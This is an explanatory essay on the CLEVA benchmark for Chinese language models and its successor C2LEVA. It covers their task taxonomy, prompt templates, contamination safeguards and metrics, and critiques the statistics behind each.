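# CLEVA's HELM-style evaluation of Chinese language models

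## HELM's design and CLEVA's split between ability and application

CLEVA (Chinese Language Models EVAluation) is an online platform for testing large language models in Chinese. A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a text called the prompt, and large ones can attempt many tasks without separate training for each. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Shanghai AI Laboratory built the platform. *CLEVA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), presented in Singapore in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, describes the platform's design and reports results for 23 models. To test a model, a user enters the address of its API (the interface through which other programs send it queries) and selects tasks and measures. CLEVA then sends the queries, collects the replies and computes the scores.

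New Chinese models were coming out almost every week in 2023, and the tests for them consisted mostly of exam questions. C-Eval and CMMLU drew on exams and reported how many answers a model got right. Those scores measure some knowledge and reasoning, but not whether the model can summarize a complaint, translate a headline or cope with a typing error. Li and colleagues found two broader projects, OpenCompass and FlagEval, too narrow as well. OpenCompass pooled 53 public datasets, but only about 74,000 of its 300,000 queries were in Chinese, and accuracy was its only measure. FlagEval used more measures, on 22 existing Chinese datasets, but lacked some important tasks. These descriptions come from a rival project and date from when the CLEVA paper was submitted. Li and colleagues also complained that different teams worded the same questions differently when testing models, and that test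 questions leaked into training data.

### The grid behind HELM

CLEVA was modelled on HELM, an English-language benchmark that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) had published the year before. In HELM, a use case to be tested is called a "scenario" and consists of a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about doctors' clinical notes in English. Each metric is a family of measures. Accuracy, for example, is calculated with a different formula for each kind of task. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) laid out scenarios and metrics as a grid and tried to fill every cell, so that readers could see trade-offs between, for example, a model's accuracy and its fairness on the same material. Before HELM, researchers generally measured accuracy on one dataset and toxic output on another.

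To choose HELM's tasks, Liang and colleagues started with the subject areas of a major conference, removed tasks unsuited to English-only text models, and kept those that ordinary users encounter. This left six tasks: question answering, information retrieval, summarization, sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and miscellaneous text classification. HELM covers them with 16 core scenarios: nine question-answering datasets, two each for retrieval and summarization, and one for each of the other three tasks. Its seven metrics are accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

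That gives 112 cells, of which the team measured 98, or 87.5%. Eight of the 14 gaps are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice datasets, where the model only picks an option and writes nothing to inspect. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarization datasets. The team doubted that automatic changes to the wording would validly measure robustness and fairness when the output is a long text.

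HELM also has seven "targeted evaluations" outside the grid, with 26 more scenarios. Three test skills (language, knowledge, reasoning) and four test risks (copyright, disinformation, bias, toxicity). They are meant to help diagnose failures. A model may score poorly on a summarization dataset because it misread the article or because it reasoned badly about it, and a test that isolates one skill might show which. Liang and colleagues say in a footnote that "core" refers to the scenarios on which they applied the full range of metrics, and does not imply that those scenarios are more important.

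### From a test item to a score

An item from CLEVA's paraphrase task shows how a cell's number is calculated. The item contains two sentences, 你的火气大吗 and 你火气大不大, which both ask whether someone has a bad temper, and a reference answer, "yes". A prompt template has blanks for the two sentences, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether they have the same meaning. CLEVA fills in the blanks, normally puts five solved examples (demonstrations) in front, and sends the prompt to the model. The item scores 1 if the model answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no". The average score over all the items is the model's accuracy on that test set with that template.

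The other metrics reuse the same items. Liang and colleagues give the example of multiple-choice anatomy questions, on which a model might have an exact-match accuracy of 0.571. Accuracy falls to 0.551 when each question is given its worst score across versions with typos and similar noise, and to 0.524 when the versions differ in dialect or in words for social groups. Comparing the model's stated probabilities with how often it was right gives a calibration error of 0.221.

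CLEVA adds prompts as a third axis, making what Li and colleagues call a Tasks × Prompts × Metrics scheme. HELM used one template for each scenario, while Li and colleagues wrote an average of 3.95 per test set, so that each task yields a spread of scores across wordings as well as a mean. They also added two metrics, diversity and privacy, to HELM's seven.

CLEVA has 31 tasks, 84 datasets and about 370,000 test items. Combining the items with different templates and automatic alterations, such as swapped synonyms, produces about 9 million queries, or roughly 24 per item. The templates multiply the total by about four and the alterations by about six. New material makes up 33.98% of the data, or about 126,000 items if that share refers to items. Scripts generated part of it, such as the abstract reasoning puzzles, and paid annotators wrote other parts. The quality rules for the new data also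 require translators to have professional certificates, which suggests that "new" includes Chinese versions of published English items.

### What went into each half

CLEVA divides its 31 tasks into two groups. The 20 *ability evaluation* tasks are each meant to isolate one skill or risk, like HELM's targeted evaluations. The 11 *application assessment* tasks resemble practical uses that draw on several skills at once, like HELM's core scenarios.

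| Half | Group | CLEVA's tasks | Nearest part of HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Language | language modelling, coreference resolution, intent understanding, Pinyin transliteration, classical Chinese | targeted: language |
| Ability | Knowledge | subject knowledge, cultural knowledge | targeted: knowledge |
| Ability | Reasoning | reasoning primitives; inductive, deductive, commonsense and mathematical reasoning; code synthesis; conceptual generalization | targeted: reasoning |
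| Ability | Harms | copyright, disinformation, bias, toxicity | four separate targeted evaluations |
| Ability | Others | mathematical calculation, instruction following | no separate group |
| Application | Shared with HELM | reading comprehension, closed-book question answering, summarization, sentiment analysis, text classification | core scenarios |
| Application | Added | translation, dialogue generation, data-to-text generation, paraphrase generation, paraphrase identification, opinion mining | outside the core |

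"Others" is a residue, and Li, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *C2LEVA*, dropped it from their successor benchmark while keeping the two halves.

Two of the language tasks have no real counterpart in an English benchmark. One is transliteration between Chinese characters and Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters with tone marks. The model must turn characters into Pinyin or work out a plausible sentence from the Pinyin alone. Given 因此，依靠科技进步 ("therefore, relying on technological progress"), it should write *yīn cǐ, yī kào kē jì jìn bù*. This skill is useful for rhyming song lyrics and for recognizing insults that people get past word filters by substituting characters that sound alike. No established measure existed for the task, so Li and colleagues treated it as translation and scored it with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference.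 A mistake in the reference can therefore lower the score of a correct answer. Later in the same example, the reference spells the particle 的 as *dí* instead of the correct *de*, so a model that gets it right loses a little. Many common characters have more than one reading, and a test like this would tend to go wrong on them, but one mistake in a printed example doesn't show how common such errors are across the test set.

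The classical Chinese task tests the older written language, which differs from modern Chinese in vocabulary and grammar but still appears in modern prose. The model must pick the line of verse that means the same as a modern sentence. One item describes continuous rain in the mountains that is just beginning to clear. All four candidate lines are about rain clearing. One has cold rain and no mountain, another has rain that fell overnight, and a third has a mountain at dawn where the rain has already stopped. Only 山雨初含霁 has both the mountain and rain that is about to stop. The choice depends on a character or two, so a model that recognizes only that the lines are about weather will do no better than guessing, which is right one time in four.

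### What moved and what dropped out

CLEVA keeps four of HELM's six core tasks: question answering (as reading comprehension and closed-book questions), summarization, sentiment analysis and text classification. It also adds six applications, which Li and colleagues describe as coming "in addition to the core scenarios of HELM", though that phrase reads as though CLEVA kept all six core tasks.

Liang and colleagues put toxicity detection in HELM's core because social media companies use it to moderate content, and they tested the toxic text that models write in a separate targeted evaluation. CLEVA moves the detection task to its ability half, under harms, where HELM had tested generation. A Chinese company looking for a model to moderate content would want that score among the applications.

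CLEVA omits information retrieval. In HELM's version of the task, the model judges whether each passage answers a query, and HELM ranks the passages by the model's probabilities. This takes many model calls for each test item, and Liang and colleagues called the approach unorthodox and a proof of concept. Cost might explain the omission, but the CLEVA paper gives no reason. The omission leaves a gap in the application half, since search is among the most common uses of language technology.

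It makes sense that CLEVA includes tasks HELM lacks. HELM had no translation task because it tested only English use, and dialogue was left to a companion project. Most Chinese models train on both Chinese and English text, so it is fair to expect them to translate.

CLEVA's reasoning tasks add less to HELM than Li and colleagues' list of additions suggests. The list includes commonsense, inductive and deductive reasoning and conceptual generalization, but HELM already had deduction and rule induction among its reasoning primitives, and commonsense questions under knowledge. CLEVA mostly turned these into separate, named tasks. Its reasoning tasks include no equivalent of HELM's tests of legal argument, law-school admission puzzles or structured-data cleaning.

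### A pair that strains the boundary

CLEVA classifies subject knowledge as an ability and closed-book question answering as an application. One subject knowledge item is "The Brahmagupta formula describes ___", and the answer is "quadrilateral". One closed-book question is "Who can describe the appearance of magnesium oxide?", and the answer is "White, loose powder". Both items require the model to recall a fact from school science or mathematics without a document to consult.

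The split can be defended because a fill-in-the-blank sentence tests little besides knowledge of the fact, while a question in a user's own words also requires the model to work out what the user wants and phrase a reply. But the two tasks are scored differently. For subject knowledge, CLEVA checks whether the right entity is the model's first guess or among its first five. For closed-book questions, it requires an exact match with the reference, so a model that answers "a white powder" fails the item even though it knows the fact. A gap between the two scores could therefore come from the phrasing of the answer as easily as from any difference between an ability and its application.

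HELM has the same overlap and handles it more openly. Liang and colleagues reuse four of their core question-answering datasets to evaluate knowledge, so the same data serves both a practical and a diagnostic purpose. CLEVA assigns each task to either ability or application, which makes its chart tidier but gives a less accurate picture of what the items demand. Paraphrase identification, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, is a similar case. CLEVA counts it as an application, but counts judging whether one sentence follows from another as commonsense reasoning.

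None of this has much effect on CLEVA's headline ranking, which pools all 31 tasks without separating ability from application. The number of tasks that depend on the same skill does affect it. Subject knowledge, cultural knowledge and closed-book questions all reward recall, so a model with a good memory benefits three times.

### The correlation check

Li and colleagues tested their taxonomy by computing Pearson's r between models' scores on each pair of ability tasks. Pearson's r is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The researchers then compared the correlations with what a person would expect.

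Much of the correlation data fits CLEVA's taxonomy. Mathematical calculation and mathematical reasoning correlate at about 0.8. Cultural knowledge, which CLEVA tests with idioms, correlates with classical Chinese at 0.85, and many Chinese idioms come from classical texts. Nearly all the reasoning tasks correlate with one another above 0.5. Most pairs of tasks from different groups show no statistically significant correlation. CLEVA concludes that these observations generally justify the taxonomy.

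Two of the correlations are unexpected. Reasoning primitives, which are abstract puzzles such as closing a long string of nested brackets, correlate with Pinyin transliteration at about 0.9, more strongly than calculation correlates with mathematical reasoning. They also correlate with classical Chinese at 0.76. CLEVA suggests that the Pinyin correlation arises because the model must follow a rule, matching each syllable to its character. It finds no easy explanation for the classical Chinese correlation, but says it reveals a difference between how language models and the human brain work.

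Differences in the models' general strength could also explain both the expected correlations and the surprising ones. The 23 models ranged from 7-billion-parameter systems with no training in following instructions to GPT-4, and a strong model tends to do well at everything. If two tasks each correlate at 0.9 with general strength and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That is about the correlation between calculation and mathematical reasoning, and a little above the one between reasoning primitives and classical Chinese.

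The correlations are also too imprecise to rank. With 23 models, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.93, and one of 0.76 has an interval of about 0.51 to 0.89, so the pair that pleased the authors and the pair that puzzled them may not differ at all. These intervals are too narrow, because they treat the models as independent when 11 of the 23 are versions or descendants of BLOOM or LLaMA. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so tasks without a significant correlation may still be related. The 20 tasks also make 190 pairs, and nine or ten of these would pass the threshold by chance if no tasks were related.

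Correlations of this kind are good evidence about whether tests are redundant. At 0.9, a straight-line prediction from the reasoning primitives accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in Pinyin scores, so the Pinyin test adds little to a ranking of these particular models. But the correlations cannot show that a task measures the skill it is named after, or that calculation is, in the authors' phrase, "almost mandatory" for mathematical reasoning. Subtracting each model's average score first would help show which pairs still correlate. A more direct test for calculation would be to give the model a calculator and see how many more word problems it solves.

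The check doesn't test the boundary between ability and application, because the published correlations cover only the ability tasks. The most interesting missing figure is the correlation between subject knowledge and closed-book question answering.

### Back into HELM

Version 0.3.0 of the HELM software later added 31 scenarios from CLEVA, one for each task, according to Stanford CRFM's *Releases* page. Researchers could then run the Chinese tests with the same program as the English ones, without using CLEVA's website.

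That route is now less secure because HELM has entered maintenance mode, effective 1 June 2026 according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers maintain the code as time allows, and the existing code and leaderboards stay public, but HELM will get no new features and its leaderboards no new results. Stanford CRFM expects the core software to keep working for some time. It is less confident about individual scenarios and models, many of which depend on outside services that can change or close, and it advises users to test the ones they need before relying on them. Volunteers still accept fixes for significant bugs, and new scenarios that are widely used, peer-reviewed or of significant interest to a particular community.

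## Standard prompts and renewed test samples

Two teams can test the same model on the same items and get different scores if they word their prompts differently. Liang and colleagues found that such differences moved one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. Many English benchmarks had well-developed prompts by 2023, but many Chinese ones were too new to have them. Li and colleagues considered scores from different evaluators incomparable and therefore untrustworthy. CLEVA fixes the data, preprocessing and prompts so that every model gets the same questions in the same words.

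HELM used one simple, generic template for each scenario because Liang and colleagues wanted to reward models that respond to plain requests without needing "model-specific incantations". They accepted that a given model might do better with another prompt. All 30 models they tested were sensitive to the prompt's formatting and to the choice and number of demonstrations, and the best settings differed from model to model. A single template therefore suits some models better than others, even though it gives them all the same conditions.

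### What four templates can show

CLEVA tests each model with about four hand-written prompt templates per test set and reports the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of its scores. For example, a model that scores 0.58, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.70 with four templates has a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of about 0.045 (0.052 with the formula statisticians often use for small samples). A second model with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.01 would be the safer choice for a company whose customers phrase things in their own way.

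Li and colleagues also say that the minimum and maximum help estimate the lower and upper bounds of a model's performance. Four templates are too few for that. If the four were a random sample of all reasonable wordings, a fifth random draw would fall outside their range two times in five, because each of the five would be equally likely to score highest or lowest. After a hundred draws beyond the first four, the chance that the best template was still among those four would be 4 in 104, or about 4%. Templates written by one team probably resemble one another more than random draws would, which narrows the range further.

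Prompts designed to raise the score can have a much larger effect. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with HELM's standard prompt and four alternatives, two of which searched automatically for good demonstrations or instructions. Taking the best result for each model raised average accuracy by about 6 percentage points and changed the rankings on five of the seven benchmarks. The small model Qwen3 4B went from 44.9% to 68.6% on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard reasoning questions. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates every model's result a little, but too little to explain a gain of almost 24 points.

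Most of the gain came from asking the model to reason step by step before answering, which alone raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%. The automatic searches added almost nothing. o3 Mini, the model that already reasoned by default, gained the least. Scores from CLEVA's templates would therefore probably understate a newer reasoning model's ability less than they did for the models of 2023.

### Demonstrations and formats

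CLEVA randomly picks five training examples as demonstrations and uses the same five in the prompt for every test item. If a classification task has more than five labels, CLEVA picks one example for each of the five most frequent labels. If the five examples don't fit into a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), CLEVA drops some. On long items, Claude, with its 100,000-token window, could therefore be given more examples than the many models with windows of about 2,000 tokens. Because CLEVA draws the examples only once, its reported standard deviation doesn't include the effect of which examples were chosen, which Liang and colleagues had found to be significant.

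The templates also turn structured data, such as tables and dialogue histories, into text. CLEVA replaces internal labels with readable ones, then writes out each entry according to a pattern, joins the entries with a separator and inserts the result into the prompt. A template can also include instructions for cleaning up the model's answer. If the options are lettered A to D, for example, CLEVA capitalizes the first letter of the reply before scoring it.

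CLEVA can present demonstrations in two styles. *Completion* joins the instruction, the solved examples and the new item into one string for the model to continue. An arithmetic prompt, for example, has lines such as "758 + 445 -> 1203" and ends with "140 + 361 ->". *Chatbot* presents the same material as a conversation in which the user has already asked each example question and the assistant has answered it. Almost all the chatbots in the 2023 test did better with Chatbot style. GPT-4 and ChatGPT did about equally well with both.

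CLEVA can present multiple-choice questions in two ways. With *Separate*, it attaches each option to the question and selects the one the model gives the highest probability. With *Joint*, the prompt lists all the options and the model writes the letter of its choice. Joint needs only one query per question, while Separate needs one per option, and Joint also works with APIs that return only text. The choice of method can greatly affect a model's score. Liang and colleagues report that OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, scored 79.1% on the commonsense test HellaSwag with Separate but 30.2%, close to chance, with Joint. The Joint prompt had five demonstrations and the Separate prompt had none, so the method may not account for the whole gap.

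In CLEVA's test, models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) likewise did much better with Separate, which restricts them to the options. Several tuned models did better with Joint. Li and colleagues suggest that some Separate templates don't list the options, so a tuned model may give a reasonable answer in words that the scoring can't match. That explains the result only if those models wrote their answers freely, because comparing probabilities requires no matching.

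For mathematical reasoning, CLEVA also has chain-of-thought templates, which ask the model to write out its steps. In one example, 8 buildings have 102 residents each, and each resident pays 9 yuan a month for water. The model works out 9 × 102 = 918 yuan per building, then 918 × 8 = 7,344 yuan in all. No other task has these templates, so the maximum scores on other tasks are for models that answer without visible reasoning.

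Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations. Most models improved with more demonstrations, but the gains levelled off at about four to eight, so five is a sensible default. Untuned models benefited most. In text classification, many models got worse, perhaps because examples from a long list of labels distracted them.

Scores varied less across prompt templates for instruction-tuned models than for untuned ones, and generally less for large models than for small ones, though GPT-4 was an exception in summarization. Nearly all models scored higher on summarization when the template contained the word *zhāiyào* ("summarize"), so this one keyword may have caused much of the variation across templates in that task.

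Some of the differences came from the scoring. Most prompts asked for the answer alone, but Claude and ChatGLM2-6B tended to give an explanation first, and CLEVA's automatic scoring then marked correct answers wrong. That is a real failure for a developer who wants to feed a model's output into other software, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model can do the sum.

### Is the model sensitive, or the scoring?

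Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, examined how much of models' sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, putting each question in 12 wordings. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the scores of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across wordings when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options, as CLEVA's Separate method does. The deviation fell to 0.005 when the model wrote its answer and a second model judged whether it matched the reference. For the four models tested both ways, the average rank correlation between wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a rule-based scorer that recognizes equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported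 sensitivity is an artifact of rigid scoring.

Their own figures show that some of the sensitivity to wording comes from the models. Human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions in all 12 wordings and found that correctness stayed the same throughout for 73% of them. Changes in the rest can cancel out in an average, so a model's score can stay steady even when the correctness of its answers to individual users depends on wording. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, only 52% of the questions had the same outcome in every wording.

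A model used as a judge also needs its own prompt. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judge models differently worded versions of the same grading instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across the reworded instructions, the judges averaged 0.47 when they graded the correctness of answers on a five-point scale. Repeating an identical prompt gave 0.89, and human graders with the reworded instructions reached 0.80. Combining the verdicts from several judge prompts improved stability considerably. Hua and colleagues asked for a simpler verdict, right or wrong, and got nearly the same results from two different judges, but they don't report rewording the judge's instructions.

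Two other results suggest that some of the variation between prompts comes from the model rather than the scoring. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers for use in search and similar tasks, so they write no answer that a scorer could misread. Yet *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that any of six such models could come first if the evaluator picked prompts to favour it. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), training on more templates raised the average and worst-template scores and reduced the variation between templates. Scoring alone could explain this second result, because training on varied prompts may teach a model the expected format, but it would not easily explain the embedding result.

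Prompt wording affects a ranking more when the models' scores are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, compared 15 models. The typical model's score moved by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Strong models stayed ahead of weak ones whatever the prompt, but a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a mid-ranked model several places. CLEVA's standard deviations help identify such near-ties, but they don't show how much of the spread comes from answers in the wrong format. Rescoring the saved answers with a method that is more tolerant of formatting would show that.

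### Fresh samples and the 70% criterion

Once a standard test's items are public, they can end up in training data. This contamination lets a model score well by remembering answers. HELM's team looked for evidence of it after testing. Some benchmarks published their questions but withheld the answers. One Chinese safety test kept its questions private and required developers to submit their models' weights, which many regard as trade secrets. Li and colleagues instead propose "mutual confidentiality", in which developers keep their weights and give CLEVA access to an API, while CLEVA exposes as little of its test data as possible by drawing a new subset for each round of its leaderboard.

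The 2023 round used 6.43% of the data. Computing time alone would justify using a sample. Testing the largest BLOOMZ model took about 1,600 GPU hours, so the full set would have taken nearly 25,000 if the time grows in proportion to the data. HELM used about 19,500 GPU hours for all its open models together.

The protection has limits. Whoever runs the API receives every question in the sample, along with five solved examples but no reference answers, and could keep a copy. Each round uses 6.43% of the data, so CLEVA could run 15 rounds without repeating an item before needing new data. About two-thirds of its data came from existing sources, much of it from public datasets that a model may have been trained on before CLEVA sampled them.

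A smaller sample also gives noisier scores. CLEVA sets the sampling rate for each task so that the sample has at least a 70% chance of ranking any two models in the right order. The 23 models form 253 pairs. If the chance were exactly 70% for every pair, about 76 pairs would be in the wrong order on average, compared with about 127 in a random ranking. The real number must be far lower than 76, because any sample of reasonable size will rank GPT-4 above an untuned 7-billion-parameter model. Pooling the tasks in the headline ranking also evens out some of the errors.

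The 70% floor matters most for models ranked next to each other. If the 6.43% refers to items, the sample had about 24,000, or roughly 280 per dataset. An accuracy of 0.64 on 280 items has a standard error of about 0.029, so two models a couple of points apart on one dataset could easily change places in the next round, even though having both answer the same items removes part of the error. Li and colleagues don't show how they derived the 70%, and it can't hold for every pair, because the chance of ordering two models correctly falls towards one half as their true scores approach each other.

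### C2LEVA and the difference between new and unseen

C2LEVA, CLEVA's successor, builds new test sets instead of sampling from a fixed pool. It covers 22 tasks in Chinese and English with 16,115 items, 7,126 of them Chinese. Li, Wong and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and averaged each score over at least five templates, except on a few tasks such as copyright. Accuracy is the only metric, so C2LEVA drops most of what CLEVA took from HELM in order to focus on contamination.

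Some of CLEVA's test items are arithmetic, logic and graph problems, generated by programs that can produce so many variations that a repeat is very unlikely. Others come from recently collected news, film reviews, books and fact-checking sites. For a typo-correction task, a program adds errors to a passage from a book to make the question, and the original passage is the right answer. Language models help write some of the disinformation items.

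Li, Wong and colleagues argue that new data is not always unseen. Someone may repost an old test question, and a crawler will collect it as fresh text. A language model asked to write new items may reproduce its own training data. C2LEVA's English book passages come from Project Gutenberg, which mostly publishes books old enough to be out of copyright, so a recent upload can contain a text that has circulated for a century. The fact-completion task draws on Wikidata, a public database whose Chinese entries change slowly, so the team creates more test items by swapping in synonyms.

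To filter out familiar text, C2LEVA uses Min-K%, which looks at the words in a passage to which a model assigns the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are high, the model has probably seen the passage before. The team can't know in advance which models it will test, and many APIs don't reveal probabilities, so it runs the check on one stand-in, Meta's Llama-3-8B. A Chinese article that Qwen had trained on and Llama had not would pass the filter.

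C2LEVA also tries to keep its released items out of future training data. A restrictive licence and an encrypted archive guard against accidental use. The team also adds a watermark, a random sequence of characters, to some items to detect cheating. If a model later assigns this sequence an unusually high probability, it has probably trained on the test. The team aimed for detection at a p-value of about 0.05, which would wrongly flag one in twenty models that had not trained on the test. With 15 such models, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%.

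Watermarks also distort the results. On fact completion, they lowered scores in 23 of 30 model-language combinations, and the average loss was 11.59% of the original score. The average loss was larger in Chinese, at 16.18%. Claude 3.5's Chinese score fell from 43.75% to 26.95%, which moved it from first place to a tie for eighth. C2LEVA therefore watermarks only 5% of the items in this task, which would reduce Claude's drop from 16.8 points to less than one.

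Li, Wong and colleagues compare the benchmark's English ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. They present the rank correlation of 0.948 as evidence that the benchmark is comprehensive and largely free of contamination. However, strong models tend to lead on both, and a moderately contaminated test could produce a similar figure. The comparison also doesn't check the Chinese half of the benchmark.

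## Scoring accuracy, calibration, robustness, efficiency and diversity

Five of CLEVA's nine metrics (accuracy, calibration, robustness, efficiency and diversity) measure how well a model performs. The other four (fairness, bias, toxicity and privacy) concern harm to people.

### Accuracy in many units

CLEVA measures accuracy with a metric suited to each task. For multiple-choice tasks, accuracy is the share of correct answers. Mathematical word problems and opinion mining require an exact match with the reference. Translation uses BLEU and summarization uses ROUGE, both of which measure overlap with a reference text. Paraphrase generation uses iBLEU, which rewards overlap with a reference paraphrase and penalizes copying the original sentence.

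CLEVA scores code synthesis with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs written by the model passes the tests. It uses k values of 1, 10 and 100. If one in ten of a model's programs solves a given problem, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.10 and its pass@10, assuming independent attempts, is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

Lower scores are better on some tasks. Language modelling uses bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text. The copyright task measures how closely a model's continuation of a book follows the original.

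Li and colleagues are inconsistent about how they score question answering. Their overview lists F1, which awards partial credit for overlapping words, but their task descriptions specify accuracy for reading comprehension and exact match for closed-book questions. Under F1, the answer "a white powder" to the magnesium oxide question would earn some credit instead of none.

An average of a BLEU score of 0.30 and a multiple-choice accuracy of 0.30 would be hard to interpret because the two metrics measure different things. On CLEVA's application tasks, the models' scores also differed clearly on multiple-choice questions but were mostly low and close together on generation tasks.

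### Calibration without probabilities

A well-calibrated model that gives its answers a probability of 0.9 is right nine times in ten. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in group i, N is the total number of answers, aᵢ is the share of the group's answers that are right and cᵢ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0.2 and 0, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. CLEVA reports ECE-10, the version with ten groups.

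A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful probabilities. The model in the example is right 65% of the time overall. If it gave every answer a probability of 0.65, its ECE would fall to zero, but a user would no longer know which answers to check first. CLEVA therefore also calculates selective classification accuracy, the accuracy on the share of answers the model is most confident about. In the original example, the most confident half has an accuracy of 0.70, slightly above the model's overall accuracy of 0.65.

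CLEVA's expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's confidence with its exact-match accuracy, which suits questions with one right answer. A good translation rarely matches its reference word for word, so ECE would count nearly every confident translation as wrong.

The formula also needs probabilities, and many APIs return only text. Li and colleagues describe a model's output as a string "together with its probability", but they don't explain how CLEVA scored calibration for models whose probabilities weren't available. The models they name in their calibration findings are all open, so an evaluator can read their probabilities directly. An evaluator could ask a closed model to state its confidence in words, but that would measure something different. *HELM Lite*, a smaller benchmark published by Liang, Mai and colleagues in December 2023, dropped calibration because many newer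 models didn't expose probabilities.

In the 2023 test, larger models tended to have higher ECE. GLM-130B and LLaMA-65B came last on calibration, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of BLOOM and BLOOMZ both did better than the 176-billion-parameter versions. Comparisons within a family are the fairest because the models share most of their design, but the test allows only two such comparisons. ECE was generally high, and Li and colleagues concluded that this made the models less useful for supporting human decisions.

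### Robustness to altered questions

To test robustness, CLEVA alters the wording of a question in ways that should leave the answer unchanged. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program called LTP first splits the text into words. CLEVA then combines three alterations:

- It replaces words with synonyms, with a probability of 0.3.
- It replaces words with others that have the same Pinyin when tones are ignored, with a probability of 0.05.
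- It swaps characters, with a probability of 0.05.

The second alteration imitates a common Chinese typing error. Many people type Pinyin and choose from a list of matching words, so someone who wants 公式 (*gōngshì*, "formula") might select 共识 (*gòngshí*, "consensus").

CLEVA calculates worst-case accuracy by taking a model's lowest score across the versions of each item, then averaging these scores over all items. Suppose a model answers the first of three items correctly in both the original and the altered wording, the second only in the original, and the third in neither. Its accuracy on the original wording is 2/3, and its worst-case accuracy is 1/3.

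Worst-case accuracy depends on how many versions of each question the evaluator tries. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each version correctly would have a worst-case accuracy of 0.81 with two versions and 0.66 with four. The drop would be smaller in practice because a model's answers to similar questions are not independent. Even so, worst-case scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of versions.

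Some alterations may also change the right answer. With a synonym rate of 0.3, a 20-word question has about six replaced words. In the classical Chinese task, where the choice among four lines of verse can depend on one or two characters, a replacement could make the question unanswerable. Li and colleagues found sentiment analysis and opinion mining especially sensitive to noise. In their opinion-mining example, the model must copy a film title from the text. If an alteration changes the title in the text but not in the reference, a model that copies the altered title scores zero. Li and colleagues say that two of the fairness alterations change the references along with the prompts, but they don't say this about the robustness alterations.

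Rankings by worst-case accuracy largely repeat rankings by accuracy. A model that falls from 0.90 to 0.80 under noise still ranks above one that falls from 0.60 to 0.58, although it lost five times as much. Li and colleagues report roughly the same trend for both metrics, with LLaMA as the exception. Liang and colleagues left the input alterations out of HELM Lite because robustness and fairness scores correlated well with accuracy in the original HELM. Reporting how much each model's accuracy drops would add more to an accuracy table than a second ranking does.

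It is unclear which models CLEVA tested for robustness. Li and colleagues say in a figure caption that they evaluated only ChatGPT and Claude-instant on robustness and fairness because the altered data was expensive to run. But in the text they discuss LLaMA's robustness and say that most models changed places on fairness, which couldn't happen with two models. The caption probably refers only to the limited-access models, most of which charge for each query. If so, the robustness ranking covers ChatGPT, Claude-instant and the 16 open models, but not GPT-4.

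### Speed and variety

CLEVA measures efficiency by the number of queries a model's API processes per second. Energy use and training costs are often confidential, so Li and colleagues settled for speed, which they could measure from outside. The figure depends on the network and servers as well as the model. If a model takes two seconds per query, a provider running one copy handles half a query per second, and a provider running 50 copies handles 25. Models that write short answers also have an advantage.

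Li and colleagues acknowledge that many of the comparisons are unfair and advise users to add other measures. They also leave efficiency out of their overall ranking, because speed means little unless we also know how good the answers are. Queries per second still matters to a customer choosing between two services, but it can change whenever a provider adds servers.

Diversity is the number of distinct word sequences divided by the total number of word sequences. *Intra-distinct* calculates this ratio within each answer and averages the results. *Inter-distinct* pools all the answers on a test set before calculating it. Suppose a model answers three questions with "I don't know". Each answer contains two different two-word sequences, so intra-distinct is 1. The pooled answers contain six sequences, only two of them distinct, so inter-distinct is 0.33. Inter-distinct therefore detects a model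 that repeats a stock reply, which intra-distinct misses. Neither measures quality, since a string of random words would score close to 1 on both.

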